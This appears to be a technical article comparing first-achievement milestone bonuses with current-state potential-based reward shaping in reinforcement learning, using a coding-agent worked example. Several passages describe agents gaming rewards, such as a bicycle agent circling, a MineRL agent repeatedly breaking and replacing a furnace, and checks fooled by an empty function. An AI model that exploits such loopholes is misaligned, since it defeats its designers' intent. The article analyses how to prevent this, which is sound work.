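# First-achievement milestone bonuses versus current-state potential differences

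## Milestones, potentials and the two ways of paying for progress

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. For long tasks, designers often add partial credit for milestones, which are checkable conditions on the way to the goal, such as "the program builds". They can give a bonus once, when the agent first reaches a milestone, and take nothing back if the agent later loses it. Alternatively, they can reward the change in a score of the current state, so that losing a milestone subtracts what gaining it added. The choice hardly matters when progress only accumulates, but it matters a good deal in work such as programming, where a step forward in one place regularly breaks something in another.

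### States, policies and returns

An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to finish. At each step the environment is in some state s, which for a coding agent would include the contents of the files, the installed packages and the output of the last command. The agent chooses an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s′). The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Rewards in this model cannot depend on earlier history either, so a reward for the *first* time something happens fits only if the state records whether it has already happened.

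A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. In a language agent the policy is the language model together with the way the software samples text from it. Training tries to find a policy with a high return, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards weighted down:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies twenty steps away counts for about 1.2 now. With γ = 1, it counts in full regardless of delay. The value function V(s) gives the agent's expected return from state s under a given policy, and an optimal policy maximizes this value in every state.

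None of this requires rewards along the way. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most tasks for language agents give a single reward at the very end, so the intermediate actions get no feedback. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. They trained a small language model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks (find an object, heat it, put it somewhere), with a reward only for finishing. They used GRPO, a training method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The trained model succeeded 76.7% of the time on tasks that a perfect player could solve in four steps or fewer, but only 53.5% of the time on tasks that needed more than seven. A model with nearly five times as many parameters did better but showed a similar drop,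 from 84.1% to 64.7%.

Part of the explanation is that attempts that reached at least one milestone and then failed received the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing. These made up between 39% and 47% of all attempts throughout the smaller model's training. Wang and colleagues also looked at actions that the model took repeatedly in identical states. At the worst point, more than 40% of these got credit in one attempt and blame in another, depending on what happened later. For example, an agent that picks up the right pan and then drops it on the way to the stove learns from that attempt that picking up the pan was a mistake.

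Partial credit is the obvious remedy. Reward that a designer adds to the task's own reward to speed up learning is called shaping reward. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) traces the word "shaping" to the experimental psychologist B. F. Skinner, who taught a rat to push a lever by first rewarding any movement toward it.

### What goes wrong when every gain pays

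The simplest shaping reward pays the agent each time it makes progress. The best-known failure of this idea involves a bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. Part of every circle heads towards the goal and earned reward, the rest cost nothing, and the agent could go round again. The learning algorithm had not malfunctioned. In Randløv and Alstrøm's own words, "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". (Tracks of Randløv's bicycle later supplied the cover design for the standard textbook of the field, Sutton and Barto (2018),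 *Reinforcement Learning*.)

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a short path to a goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, a reward of −1 for each step, and no discounting. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward gives a net reward of 2 and a step back gives −1, so stepping forward and then back gives a net gain of 1. The agent can repeat this indefinitely and, given enough time, collect more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

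Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this experimentally. Their agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from one corner to the opposite one, with up to 10,000 steps per episode, and it received an extra reward of 1 for every move right or down, the directions that brought it closer. Over 100 episodes, averaged across 50 runs, the agent got worse with practice because it discovered that it could collect the bonus repeatedly by moving in cycles. When the researchers converted the same advice into a form that deducts reward when the agent moves back, it learned much faster than an agent with no advice. The plain bonus did less damage in their second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Success in that task means continuing for as long as possible, so there is no end point for the agent to neglect.

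Milestone rewards can be exploited in the same way. MineRL is a collection of training environments built on the game Minecraft, and one of its tasks is to obtain a diamond by way of simpler items such as logs, a pickaxe and a furnace. In the forum thread *Repeated reward for logs and furnace*, a user reported that one version of the software rewarded the agent whenever its furnace count went from zero to one. The agent could therefore earn another 32 points each time it put its furnace down, broke it and picked it up again. It could also repeatedly use up its logs and chop another tree for one more point. A reply to lugi7's question in *The difference between ObtainDiamondVectorObf and ObtainDiamondDenseVectorObf* explains that MineRL's designers offered two reward rules. The "dense" version of the task rewards the agent every time it obtains an item on the list, while the ordinary version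 rewards it only once per item.

Rewarding each item only once closes the loophole, since a second furnace adds no reward. The other way to close it is to keep rewarding every gain but also penalize every loss.

### Paying for the change in a potential

The general form of the second repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Attach to each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which scores how far the task has come. Any function will do. Then, whenever the environment moves from s to s′, add to the task's own reward the shaping reward

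F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the agent already uses. Ng and colleagues proved that this leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were: a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The guarantee extends to nearly optimal policies too, as Klassen notes, because the shaping changes the value of a state by the same amount under every policy.

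The proof rests on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Take an episode of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and add up the shaping rewards with their discounts:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

= γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

= γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so over an episode of N steps the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), the form given by Grześ (2017) in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The states visited in between don't affect this total. The potential of the first state is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cannot favour one policy over another. The potential of the last state depends on what the agent does, so Grześ requires it to be zero wherever an episode stops. If the episode never stops and γ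 is below 1, the last term shrinks towards zero. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) explain in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that shaping lowers the value of every available action in a given state by the same Φ(s), so it does not change which action is best.

The reward on Klassen's path can be repaired with a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4, so stepping forward and back loses 2 in total, the same as two wasted steps in the original task. The bicycle would gain nothing by circling either. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares the potential to a landscape over the states. The agent gains shaping reward when it climbs and loses it when it descends, and with γ = 1 any path that ends where it began earns no shaping reward overall.

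Shaping helps because it rewards the agent for a good step immediately instead of at the end of the episode, even though the total shaping reward depends only on the first and last states. Wiewiora showed that in Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state, adding the potential differences has the same effect on behaviour as starting the table at Φ instead of at zero. The potential is therefore a first guess at how promising each state is. The best guess is the optimal value function, which would leave the agent almost nothing to learn. A bad guess can slow learning, though it doesn't change the optimal policies.

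The 1999 paper also contains a converse. If a designer adds a reward that is not the difference in a potential over states, the addition will make a worse policy look best in some environments, and the designer can rule this out only by knowing more about the environment. A bonus for the first time a milestone becomes true is not such a difference when the state describes only the present, but it can become one if the potential may depend on the history of the episode.

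One of the paper's own experiments is an early example of milestones. An agent on a grid had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. The state recorded which flags the agent had collected, and the agent could not drop one. Because of this, rewarding each flag once and rewarding changes in the number of flags held amount to the same thing while the agent is collecting flags, so the example would not help a designer choose between them.

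Researchers still use the theorem. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way of giving language agents feedback at each turn, describes potential differences as a denser signal that preserves the task's objective "under standard assumptions". For long tasks in which agents can lose progress, much depends on those assumptions and on what information the designer includes in the potential.

### The two schemes and a worked example

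A **first-achievement bonus** is a fixed reward that the agent receives the first time a milestone becomes true in an episode. That milestone brings no further reward or penalty, whatever happens to it later. A **current-state potential difference** is a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step, where Φ depends only on the environment's current state, for instance on how many milestones are true in it.

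Consider a coding agent whose job is to move a program to a new version of a library and then add a feature that needs it. There are three milestones:

- A: the program builds
- B: the library is upgraded
- C: the new feature runs

A, B and C are all false at the start. Each is worth 1 in partial credit under either scheme. The task itself gives a reward of 10 if all three are true when the episode ends; it isn't enough for each to have been true at some point.

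The comparison uses four runs. In the straight run, the agent fixes the build, upgrades the library and gets the feature working without anything breaking along the way. This can happen if the new library version still works with the old code.

An agent must often give up a milestone for a time in order to finish a task. A stretch of work in which this happens is called a detour. In the detour run, the agent fixes the build (A) and then upgrades the library (B), which breaks the build because the program calls functions that the new version no longer has. The agent rewrites those calls, the program builds again, and the agent adds the feature. With this library, the agent could not reach B without temporarily losing A.

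In the careless run, the agent fixes the build and upgrades the library. Then, while tidying the project folder, it restores an old configuration file that reverses the upgrade and breaks the build, and the episode ends. In the loop run, the agent repairs the one line that stops the program from building, then breaks it again. It does this five times without touching the library.

| Run | Milestones true after each change | At the end |
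|---|---|---|
| Straight | A; then A and B; then A, B and C | All true, success |
| Detour | A; then B only; then A and B; then A, B and C | All true, success |
| Careless | A; then A and B; then none | None true, failure |
| Loop | A; then none; the same pair five times in all | None true, failure |

Every run except the straight one contains lost progress, meaning a milestone that was true and has become false. In those three runs, A is *required again* from the moment it breaks, meaning that the task cannot succeed until A is true again. The detour run ends with A repaired, while the careless and loop runs end with it broken.

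## The one-time bonus as a potential over what has been achieved

In the loop run, the agent repairs the build five times, and a first-achievement bonus gives it 1 for the first repair and nothing for the other four. A potential over the history can reproduce this bonus, but a potential over the current state can't, because the program builds after the second repair exactly as it did after the first.

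### The equivalence without discounting

Write h for the history of an episode so far, meaning the list of states from s₀ to the present one. The achieved set of h contains every milestone that was true in at least one of those states. Give each milestone a worth, and let Φ(h) be the summed worth of the achieved set. When the environment moves to a new state, h grows by one entry and becomes h′. The achieved set either stays the same or gains whatever has just become true for the first time, so

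Φ(h′) − Φ(h) = the worth of the milestones first reached at this step

The right-hand side is the first-achievement bonus. Breaking a milestone does not change Φ, because the milestone was still true at some point, so the difference is never negative.

In the worked example, where A, B and C are worth 1 each, the straight run earns 1 three times, for a total of 3. The detour run also earns 3, because the second repair of A earns nothing. The careless run earns 2 and keeps both bonuses after the old configuration file undoes the work. Each total equals the potential of the final history, because the potential starts at zero and the intermediate values cancel.

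With γ = 1, then, both ways of giving partial credit are potential differences, and they differ only in what the potential depends on. Discounting and the end of the episode complicate this.

### What discounting adds

The shaping reward that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless has a γ in front of the new potential. Subtracting it from the plain bonus gives

[Φ(h′) − Φ(h)] − [γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)] = (1 − γ)Φ(h′)

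If γ is below 1, the plain bonus exceeds the harmless reward by this amount at every step, including steps on which nothing happens.

Take γ = 0.9 and a single milestone worth 1. On reaching it the agent receives 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. On each later step it receives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, whether or not the milestone is still true. When the episode ends the potential drops to zero and the agent receives −1. If it reaches the milestone on its first action and finishes on its fourth, the discounted sum is

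0.9 − (0.9 × 0.1) − (0.81 × 0.1) − (0.729 × 1) = 0

These payments work like a loan. The agent receives 0.9 up front, pays 0.1 in interest each step, and at the end repays the 0.9 with a last 0.1 of interest. The interest rate of one ninth per step exactly matches the discounting at γ = 0.9, so the discounted payments sum to zero however long the loan runs. They still work as shaping because the agent receives the 0.9 as soon as it takes the useful step.

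The plain bonus is worth more the sooner it comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 1 is worth 0.729 if it is three steps away and 0.349 if it is ten steps away. The plain bonus therefore rewards speed in reaching the milestone as well as progress, but reaching the milestone sooner does not necessarily mean finishing the task sooner.

Suppose one route gets the program building on the first action and finishes the task on the fifth. A second route gets the program building and finishes the task on the fourth action. After discounting, the task's reward of 10 is worth 6.56 by the first route and 7.29 by the second. A plain bonus of 1 for the build leaves the second route ahead, by 8.02 to 7.56, but a bonus of 3 puts the first route ahead, by 9.56 to 9.48. Giving the bonus as a potential difference adds a total of zero to both routes, whatever the milestone is worth.

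When there are several milestones, the interest grows as more of them are achieved. In the table, each change in the detour run counts as one step, and an added final action ends the episode.

| Step in the detour run | Achieved set | Plain bonus | γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A becomes true | A | 1 | 0.9 |
| B becomes true, A breaks | A, B | 1 | 0.8 |
| A becomes true again | A, B | 0 | −0.2 |
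| C becomes true | A, B, C | 1 | 0.7 |
| The episode ends | potential set to zero | 0 | −3 |

The discounted sum of the last column is zero. Any step that adds no milestone while A and B are in the achieved set gets −0.2, so the broken build is not the reason for the −0.2 in the third row.

### The proof for potentials over histories

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a potential can depend on the whole history without changing the optimal policies. They used this result in a method where people name a few intermediate states worth reaching, called subgoals. The potential is a constant η times the number of subgoals the agent has reached so far, which is the achieved-set potential with equal worths. They tested the method on two navigation tasks and a robot arm.

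The argument follows the one for potentials over states. Along any continuation of the episode from history h, the later potentials cancel and only the starting one remains:

shaped return = original return − Φ(h)

Next, average over everything that might happen after the agent takes some action a. Writing Q(h, a) for the expected return after that action, the result is

shaped Q(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Φ(h)

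The agent's choice cannot change the history h that precedes it, so the best action remains the same. This argument does not require Φ to depend on only a single state.

The first step is weak because Okudo and Yamada drop a term without comment when they let the sum run to infinity. If the sum stops after T steps, the cancellation also leaves γᵀΦ(final history). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), a mathematical treatment of potential shaping, gives the conditions under which this term vanishes: the episode must go on forever, γ must be below 1 and Φ must be bounded. A finite list of milestones bounds Φ, but the other two conditions are harder to meet. Okudo and Yamada's definitions allow γ = 1, in which case the term never shrinks. Their episodes also end, and their algorithm does not reset the potential when they do.

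How much this matters depends on the subgoals' worth, the discount factor and the episode length. In their grid of four connected rooms, each of two subgoals was worth 0.01 and the goal was worth 1, so the leftover could not exceed 0.02. If the subgoals were worth more, the leftover could decide the outcome. At γ = 0.99, a 100-step episode leaves 37% of the total worth of what the agent has achieved.

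Setting the final potential to zero, as Grześ requires, solves this problem because the last step then takes back all the shaping reward the agent has received. This is the −3 in the table's last row. Bahrpeyma's (2026) review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the condition slightly more loosely. In a task that ends, the final potential may be any value that does not depend on the agent's preceding action, and zero is the convention.

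Successes and failures must therefore end at the same potential, which can produce odd-looking rewards. *Reward Machines* (2020) attaches potentials to the states of a small automaton that tracks which steps of a task the agent has completed. In one example, the agent must fetch a coffee without breaking a decoration, and the automatically computed potentials are −0.9 before it has the coffee and −1 afterwards. Breaking a decoration ends the episode at potential zero, so the agent receives +0.9 or +1.0 when it fails. The guarantee still holds because the agent would have received the same sum, suitably discounted, however the episode ended.

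Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, give a more careful proof that keeps the final term in view. They were interested in rewards for novelty and surprise, which depend on everything the agent has seen before, and so they let the potential depend on any variables at all. In an episode of N steps, shaping changes the expected return from step t onwards by the expected value of

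γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ(final) − Φ(at step t)

Optimal policies stay optimal if, at every step t, this quantity does not depend on the action taken at t. With an achieved-set potential, the second term does not depend on that action, but the first does, because the action affects which milestones the agent goes on to reach.

Forbes and colleagues point out that a final potential of zero is only one way to meet the condition. Their method leaves each extra reward unchanged until the last step, then subtracts the total, with each reward scaled up for the time since the agent received it. A designer can therefore keep the plain milestone bonus even when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 received three steps before the end leads to a deduction of 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.37, at the last step.

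They see an advantage in the long delay between the bonus and the deduction, because a learning agent is slow to discover that the two cancel and the bonus keeps guiding it in the meantime. The drawback is that steady bonuses followed by one large deduction at first teach the agent that the late parts of an episode are bad, which is misleading when the goal lies there. To soften this, they subtract a running average from each bonus. A generalization of the method lets the designer choose when to deduct each bonus, provided each is deducted exactly once and never before it is given.

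### Potentials that change with time

Devlin and Kudenko had earlier relaxed the 1999 theorem in a different way, by letting a state's potential change during learning. Their shaping reward is γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived at s and s′. The potentials still cancel as long as the value subtracted on leaving a state is the one added on arriving there, even if the state's potential has since changed.

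The one-time bonus follows the same rule, but it is a simpler case because the formula for Φ stays fixed while its input, the achieved set, grows. Bahrpeyma accordingly classes potentials over the steps of a plan, or over the states of a reward machine, as ordinary fixed shaping on an enlarged state. On this view, once the state includes the achieved set, Φ is a function of the state and the 1999 result applies, again with zero potential at the end.

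The difference matters for Wiewiora's result that shaping is equivalent to starting a table of action values at Φ. Devlin and Kudenko show that the equivalence fails when potentials change with time, because a starting value cannot reflect later changes. For an achieved-set potential, the equivalence holds if the table has a separate row for every combination of environment state and achieved set. If the table has only one row per environment state, no starting value is right for a program that doesn't build, because its potential is 0 before the first repair and 1 once that repair has come undone.

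### What the agent must be able to remember

Rewards for a first occurrence have a longer history in planning research, where the memory problem came up early. Building on their paper from the year before, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, expressed such rewards in a logic with operators for the past, such as "previously" and "at some time up to now". *Representing Rewards with PLTL* (Thiébaux, 2006) gives a formula in that logic that rewards the first occurrence of f when f is true now and had never been true as of the previous step. A shorter formula rewards every state from the first occurrence onwards. That second reward is the surplus (1 − γ)Φ(h′) from the discounting calculation. When γ is below 1, a plain bonus is therefore harmless shaping plus a small reward at every step from the achievement onwards.

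Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, work through a small example. A condition p is false in the starting state. One action makes it true with probability 0.1, another with probability 0.5, and once p is true the agent can either stay or go back to the start. The agent is rewarded only the first time p is true. Since the same state can be rewarded on one visit and not on the next, a policy has to map histories to actions. Adding one bit to the state, recording whether p has already been true, restores the usual Markov model and increases the number of states from two to four.

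Without that bit, an agent can misjudge the value of going back. Suppose the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. Before p has ever been true, the starting state is worth about 0.91 to an agent that takes the better action. After the agent has collected its reward and gone back, the same state is worth 0. A value estimate that takes only the environment's state as input has to give both cases the same value, somewhere in between. Going back then looks worthwhile to an agent that can earn nothing more from it. A coding agent in this position would have a reason to break a working build in the hope of earning a second bonus for repairing it. The reward rule excludes the loop run, but an agent using a value estimate without memory can still follow it, at least for a while.

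The damage depends on the training method. Q-learning and similar methods can make this error because they update the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next. Methods such as GRPO can't make it, because they keep no value estimates for states and compare the actual total rewards of whole attempts, and no attempt collects the bonus twice. Their training signal is still somewhat noisy if they credit actions by the reward that follows them, because the same action in the same environment state earns 1 in one attempt and 0 in another.

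Keeping the memory up to date is easy. Bacchus and colleagues add variables to the state whose new values follow from their old values and the current state. A flag for "p has been true" is on if p is true now or if the flag was on a step ago, so there is no need to store the full history. But three milestones that can come in any order give up to eight possible sets of achieved milestones, and twenty give about a million. This multiplies the rows of a table by the same factor, whereas a neural network can easily handle twenty extra inputs.

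A language agent may already have the information in the flags, because its context, the text the model reads before each action, usually contains the transcript of the episode so far. If the transcript shows a successful build forty commands ago, the policy has the information it needs to tell a second repair from a first. However, the transcript may not show which bonuses the agent has already received if the training software runs its checks separately and never shows the agent the results. A value network that receives only the latest output lacks this information even when the policy has the full transcript.

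Truncation can also remove the record of which milestones the agent has reached. On long tasks, the software around the model often drops the oldest turns or replaces them with a summary to fit the model's context window. Once the line recording the first successful build is gone, a second repair looks the same as a first. This will be common, because long tasks are also the ones that most need partial credit. The simplest fix is to keep a list of the milestones reached so far in a part of the prompt that the software never cuts. If the designer would rather not show the agent how its rewards work, giving the list only to the value network is enough to correct the estimates during training.

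### The best score so far

Some progress comes as a number, such as the share of tests that pass. Let g(s) be that score in state s, and let M be the highest score in the history up to now. With M as the potential and γ = 1, the reward is the increase in the best score so far:

M′ − M = g(s′) − M if the new score beats the record, and 0 otherwise

If the number of passing tests goes from 20 to 35, then to 30, 33 and 41, the rewards are 15, 0, 0 and 6. They add up to 21, which is the final record minus the starting score. The agent gets nothing for going from 30 to 33 because it had already reached 35. Each possible score is a milestone ("at least 21 tests pass", "at least 22 tests pass" and so on), and the agent is rewarded once for each. With γ below 1, the version that leaves the optimal policy unchanged is γM′ − M, where M and M′ are the records before and after the step. As before, this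 subtracts (1 − γ)M on each step that sets no new record, and subtracts M when the episode ends.

The memory is now a single number, and Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) show in *To the Max* why the agent needs it. They train agents to maximize the highest reward in an episode instead of the sum. Without discounting, this is the same objective as collecting each increase in the record and keeping it. In their example, an agent first receives 6 and then chooses between a gamble that gives 12 or 0 with equal chances and a safer option that gives 9 or 7. The gamble averages 6 and the safer option 8, so an agent that ignores the past picks the safer one. But because the agent already has the 6, the gamble leads to a best reward of 12 or 6, which averages 9, while the safer option still averages 8. Veviurko and colleagues therefore give the value function the best reward so far as an extra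 input. Earlier methods lacked this input and were correct only in deterministic environments.

The same example shows that when the record can only rise, the agent can gamble without losing any reward it has already earned. Such a record also makes measurement errors permanent. If an unreliable test passes once by luck, the record rises, and the agent gets no reward for making that test pass properly later.

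A designer with several milestones can take the maximum so far for each one and add them up, which counts the achieved set, or take the maximum number that have been true *at the same time*, which is stricter. In the detour run, the upgrade that makes B true also breaks A, so the number true at once stays at 1 and, under the stricter reward, the agent earns nothing for B until it has repaired the build. It still earns 3 over the whole run, but an agent that only swaps one milestone for another earns 1 instead of 2 or 3.

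## Potential differences over the current state and their charge for lost progress

The current-state scheme needs no record of the past. Its potential Φ(s) is the summed worth of the milestones that are true in state s now, and with γ = 1 the reward for a step is

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = worth of milestones that became true − worth of milestones that became false

Agents sometimes lose progress, though most runs don't end with a loss. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks with partial credit, reports 65 runs that finished more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, while 181 runs gained more than 0.05 after the first hour. The losses cluster in games and puzzles, where a later action can damage the state or overwrite a useful output.

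### Three runs, step by step

The table prices the runs of the worked example, with each milestone worth 1 and γ = 1.

| Run | What the agent does | True afterwards | Current-state reward | One-time bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Fixes the build | A | +1 | 1 |
| | Upgrades the library, which breaks the build | B | 0 | 1 |
| | Rewrites the outdated calls | A, B | +1 | 0 |
| | Adds the feature | A, B, C | +1 | 1 |
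| Careless | Fixes the build | A | +1 | 1 |
| | Upgrades the library | A, B | +1 | 1 |
| | Restores the old configuration file | none | −2 | 0 |
| Loop | Repairs the line for the first time | A | +1 | 1 |
| | Breaks it | none | −1 | 0 |
| | Each later repair | A | +1 | 0 |
| | Each later break | none | −1 | 0 |

In the careless run, the command that did the damage receives the −2 as soon as the agent runs it. Under the one-time bonus, that command receives 0, the same as listing the files in a folder. In the loop run, every break subtracts as much reward as the repair before it added.

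The detour run has no negative reward, because the upgrade gains B and loses A in the same step. The upgrade therefore earns 0, even though the task requires it. The repair that follows earns +1 under the current-state reward but nothing under the one-time bonus, so the current-state reward gives the agent a reason to finish it.

That 0 depends on the worths the designer sets and on how the agent divides up its work. If A were worth 2, the upgrade would get −1. If the agent removes the old library with one command and installs the new version with the next, the removal breaks the build and gets −1, and the installation gets +1. Penalizing a necessary command in this way can teach the agent to avoid the only route to the goal.

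A designer can look for such penalties before training. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, built 1,170 computer tasks that score the agent's workspace, and the score falls when the agent destroys finished work. They accept a task only if its score rises steadily along a reference solution. This check would reject the worked example if its reference solution removed the old library first.

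Milestones can also depend on one another. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin et al., 2026) trains agents that inspect a series of images and save notes for later steps. A milestone counts only while all its prerequisites hold. If the agent corrupts a note that supports three later findings, it loses credit for the note and all three findings. Without this rule, it would lose credit only for the note, even though the findings no longer have any evidence behind them.

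The rule makes the penalty proportionate to the damage, but it also increases the penalty for detours. Suppose that B in the worked example counts only while the program builds. The upgrade then gets −1 instead of 0, and the repair gets +2 because the upgrade is credited only when the program builds again.

### When the penalty falls on the wrong action

The reward goes to the action just before the check's result changes. Suppose a coding agent deletes a source file, but the program still builds because a compiled copy remains. Twenty commands later, the agent clears the build cache as routine cleanup, and the build fails. The agent gets −1 for clearing the cache and 0 for deleting the file.

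The environment can also cause a loss. If a package server goes offline while the agent is reading a log, that action gets −1. Over many episodes, random outages coincide with all kinds of actions, so their effects roughly average out. The cache error doesn't average out, because clearing the cache regularly comes just before the failure.

Stricter checks solve part of this. A check that builds the program from scratch in a clean copy of the project would fail right after the deletion, so the penalty would fall on the command responsible. But such builds are slow, and a designer who runs them only every ten commands to save time can't tell which of the ten caused the loss.

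### Loops, with and without the discount factor

With γ = 1, any loop that returns to the same set of true milestones earns zero. Chen and colleagues prove a converse. Let F(x, y) be a reward that depends only on the potentials x before a step and y after it, and suppose that every loop earns zero in total. Let h(x) = F(0, x).

- Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0.
- The loop 0 → x → 0 gives F(x, 0) = −h(x).
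- The loop 0 → x → y → 0 gives h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, so F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x).

A designer who wants to rule out profitable loops without storing any history must therefore use a potential difference, which penalizes every loss of progress in full. A one-time bonus avoids this penalty only because it uses a record of whether the milestone has been reached before.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested what happens without the charge for lost progress. Their agent had to cross a small grid through a single gap in a line of wall or lava, and it could see only nearby squares. One version of the reward gave a bonus for each move that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moves that increased it. The agent failed to learn the task in all 20 training runs with this reward, and the trained agents moved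 in loops in almost every test episode.

With the charge restored and the same distance measure, the average final success rate was 97% with a wall and 61% with lava. Agents without shaping reached 100% and 76%, so the charge prevented the collapse but did not make this potential useful. A straight line to the goal often runs into the obstacle. A potential based on the shortest open path raised success with lava to 93%.

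With γ below 1 and inside the formula, a loop still earns nothing. Take a milestone worth b, with nothing else true. Gaining it gives γb, and losing it on the next step gives −b, which the agent discounts by γ:

γb + γ(−b) = 0

If the agent holds the milestone for some steps between gaining and losing it, it incurs a penalty of (1 − γ)b on each of those steps, and the discounted total is still zero. Other milestones that stay true throughout add their own penalties, but the agent would also incur those by standing still.

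When the potential is large, this interest can make the reward for a small improvement negative, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.99 and one point of potential for each passing test, an agent that goes from 150 passing tests to 151 gets 0.99 × 151 − 150 = −0.51. Above 99 passing tests, fixing one more gets a negative reward. This doesn't change the optimal policies.

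Many designers therefore leave γ out of the difference and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while still discounting the return. Jeon, Heim and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, where they trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They kept a discount factor of 0.99 in the learning algorithm but set it to 1 in the shaping reward, because the exact formula had made learning unstable. Training became faster and more stable, though they knowingly gave up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

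Without γ in the difference, loops do earn something. An agent that gains and loses a milestone on alternate steps for ever collects

b − γb + γ²b − γ³b + … = b / (1 + γ)

With γ = 0.99 this is about 0.503b, less than the b an agent receives for gaining the milestone and holding it. Toggling earns more than never reaching the milestone, which earns 0, but an agent that can toggle a milestone can also hold it.

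As with the plain one-time bonus, leaving out γ adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, which here is a small reward for each milestone that is currently true. An agent that toggles a milestone receives this reward on every other step. The added term also penalizes detours. Giving up a milestone and regaining it k steps later yields −b + γᵏb, discounted to the moment of the loss. For a detour of 50 steps at γ = 0.99, this is about −0.39b, whereas the exact formula does not penalize the detour.

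### Unreliable checks

Checks are sometimes wrong. A test can pass by luck, and a language model that judges screenshots can accept a half-finished form. If a check wrongly reports a milestone as true for a single step, the agent keeps a one-time bonus permanently, just as it keeps the reward for a record set by luck. With γ = 1, the current-state scheme adds b and then subtracts it on the next step.

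Chen and colleagues work this out for errors of any size. If the measured potential is wrong by ηₜ at step t, the errors change the episode's total by

η(last step) − η(first step)

because all the others cancel. They still distort the rewards of the actions on either side of each error.

The difference between the schemes grows with the length of the episode. If a check has a 1% chance of a false positive at each step and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful one-time bonus within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With three such milestones, the chance of at least one wrongful bonus is about 95%. Under the current-state scheme, the total for one milestone is wrong only if the check errs in the final state, a 1% chance.

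Independence is a generous assumption, however, because a check that accepts an empty function as a working feature will accept it at every step. Both schemes will then reward the empty function for as long as it stays there. Hu and colleagues try to prevent this by comparing the workspace with a known correct answer, instead of asking a language model to judge it, and by requiring 14 attempts at cheating to score zero.

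Repeating the check helps only with random errors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes ZeroGUI, a system that queries a model judge several times and requires a unanimous verdict. Two independent queries, each with a 1% error rate, would both be wrong 0.01% of the time, which would cut the chance of a wrongful bonus in 100 steps from 63% to about 1%.

Several experiments suggest that mistaken rewards do more harm than missing ones. In a controlled test, *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reports that performance dropped sharply as false positives increased, while agents coped much better with false negatives. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports the same pattern in training language models, with the total amount of error held equal.

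Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the test closest to a one-time milestone bonus in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They gave agents the correct subgoal rewards plus one-off rewards of 0.1 at some irrelevant places, and compared them with agents that missed some of the correct rewards. The small wrongful rewards did more damage than the missing ones.

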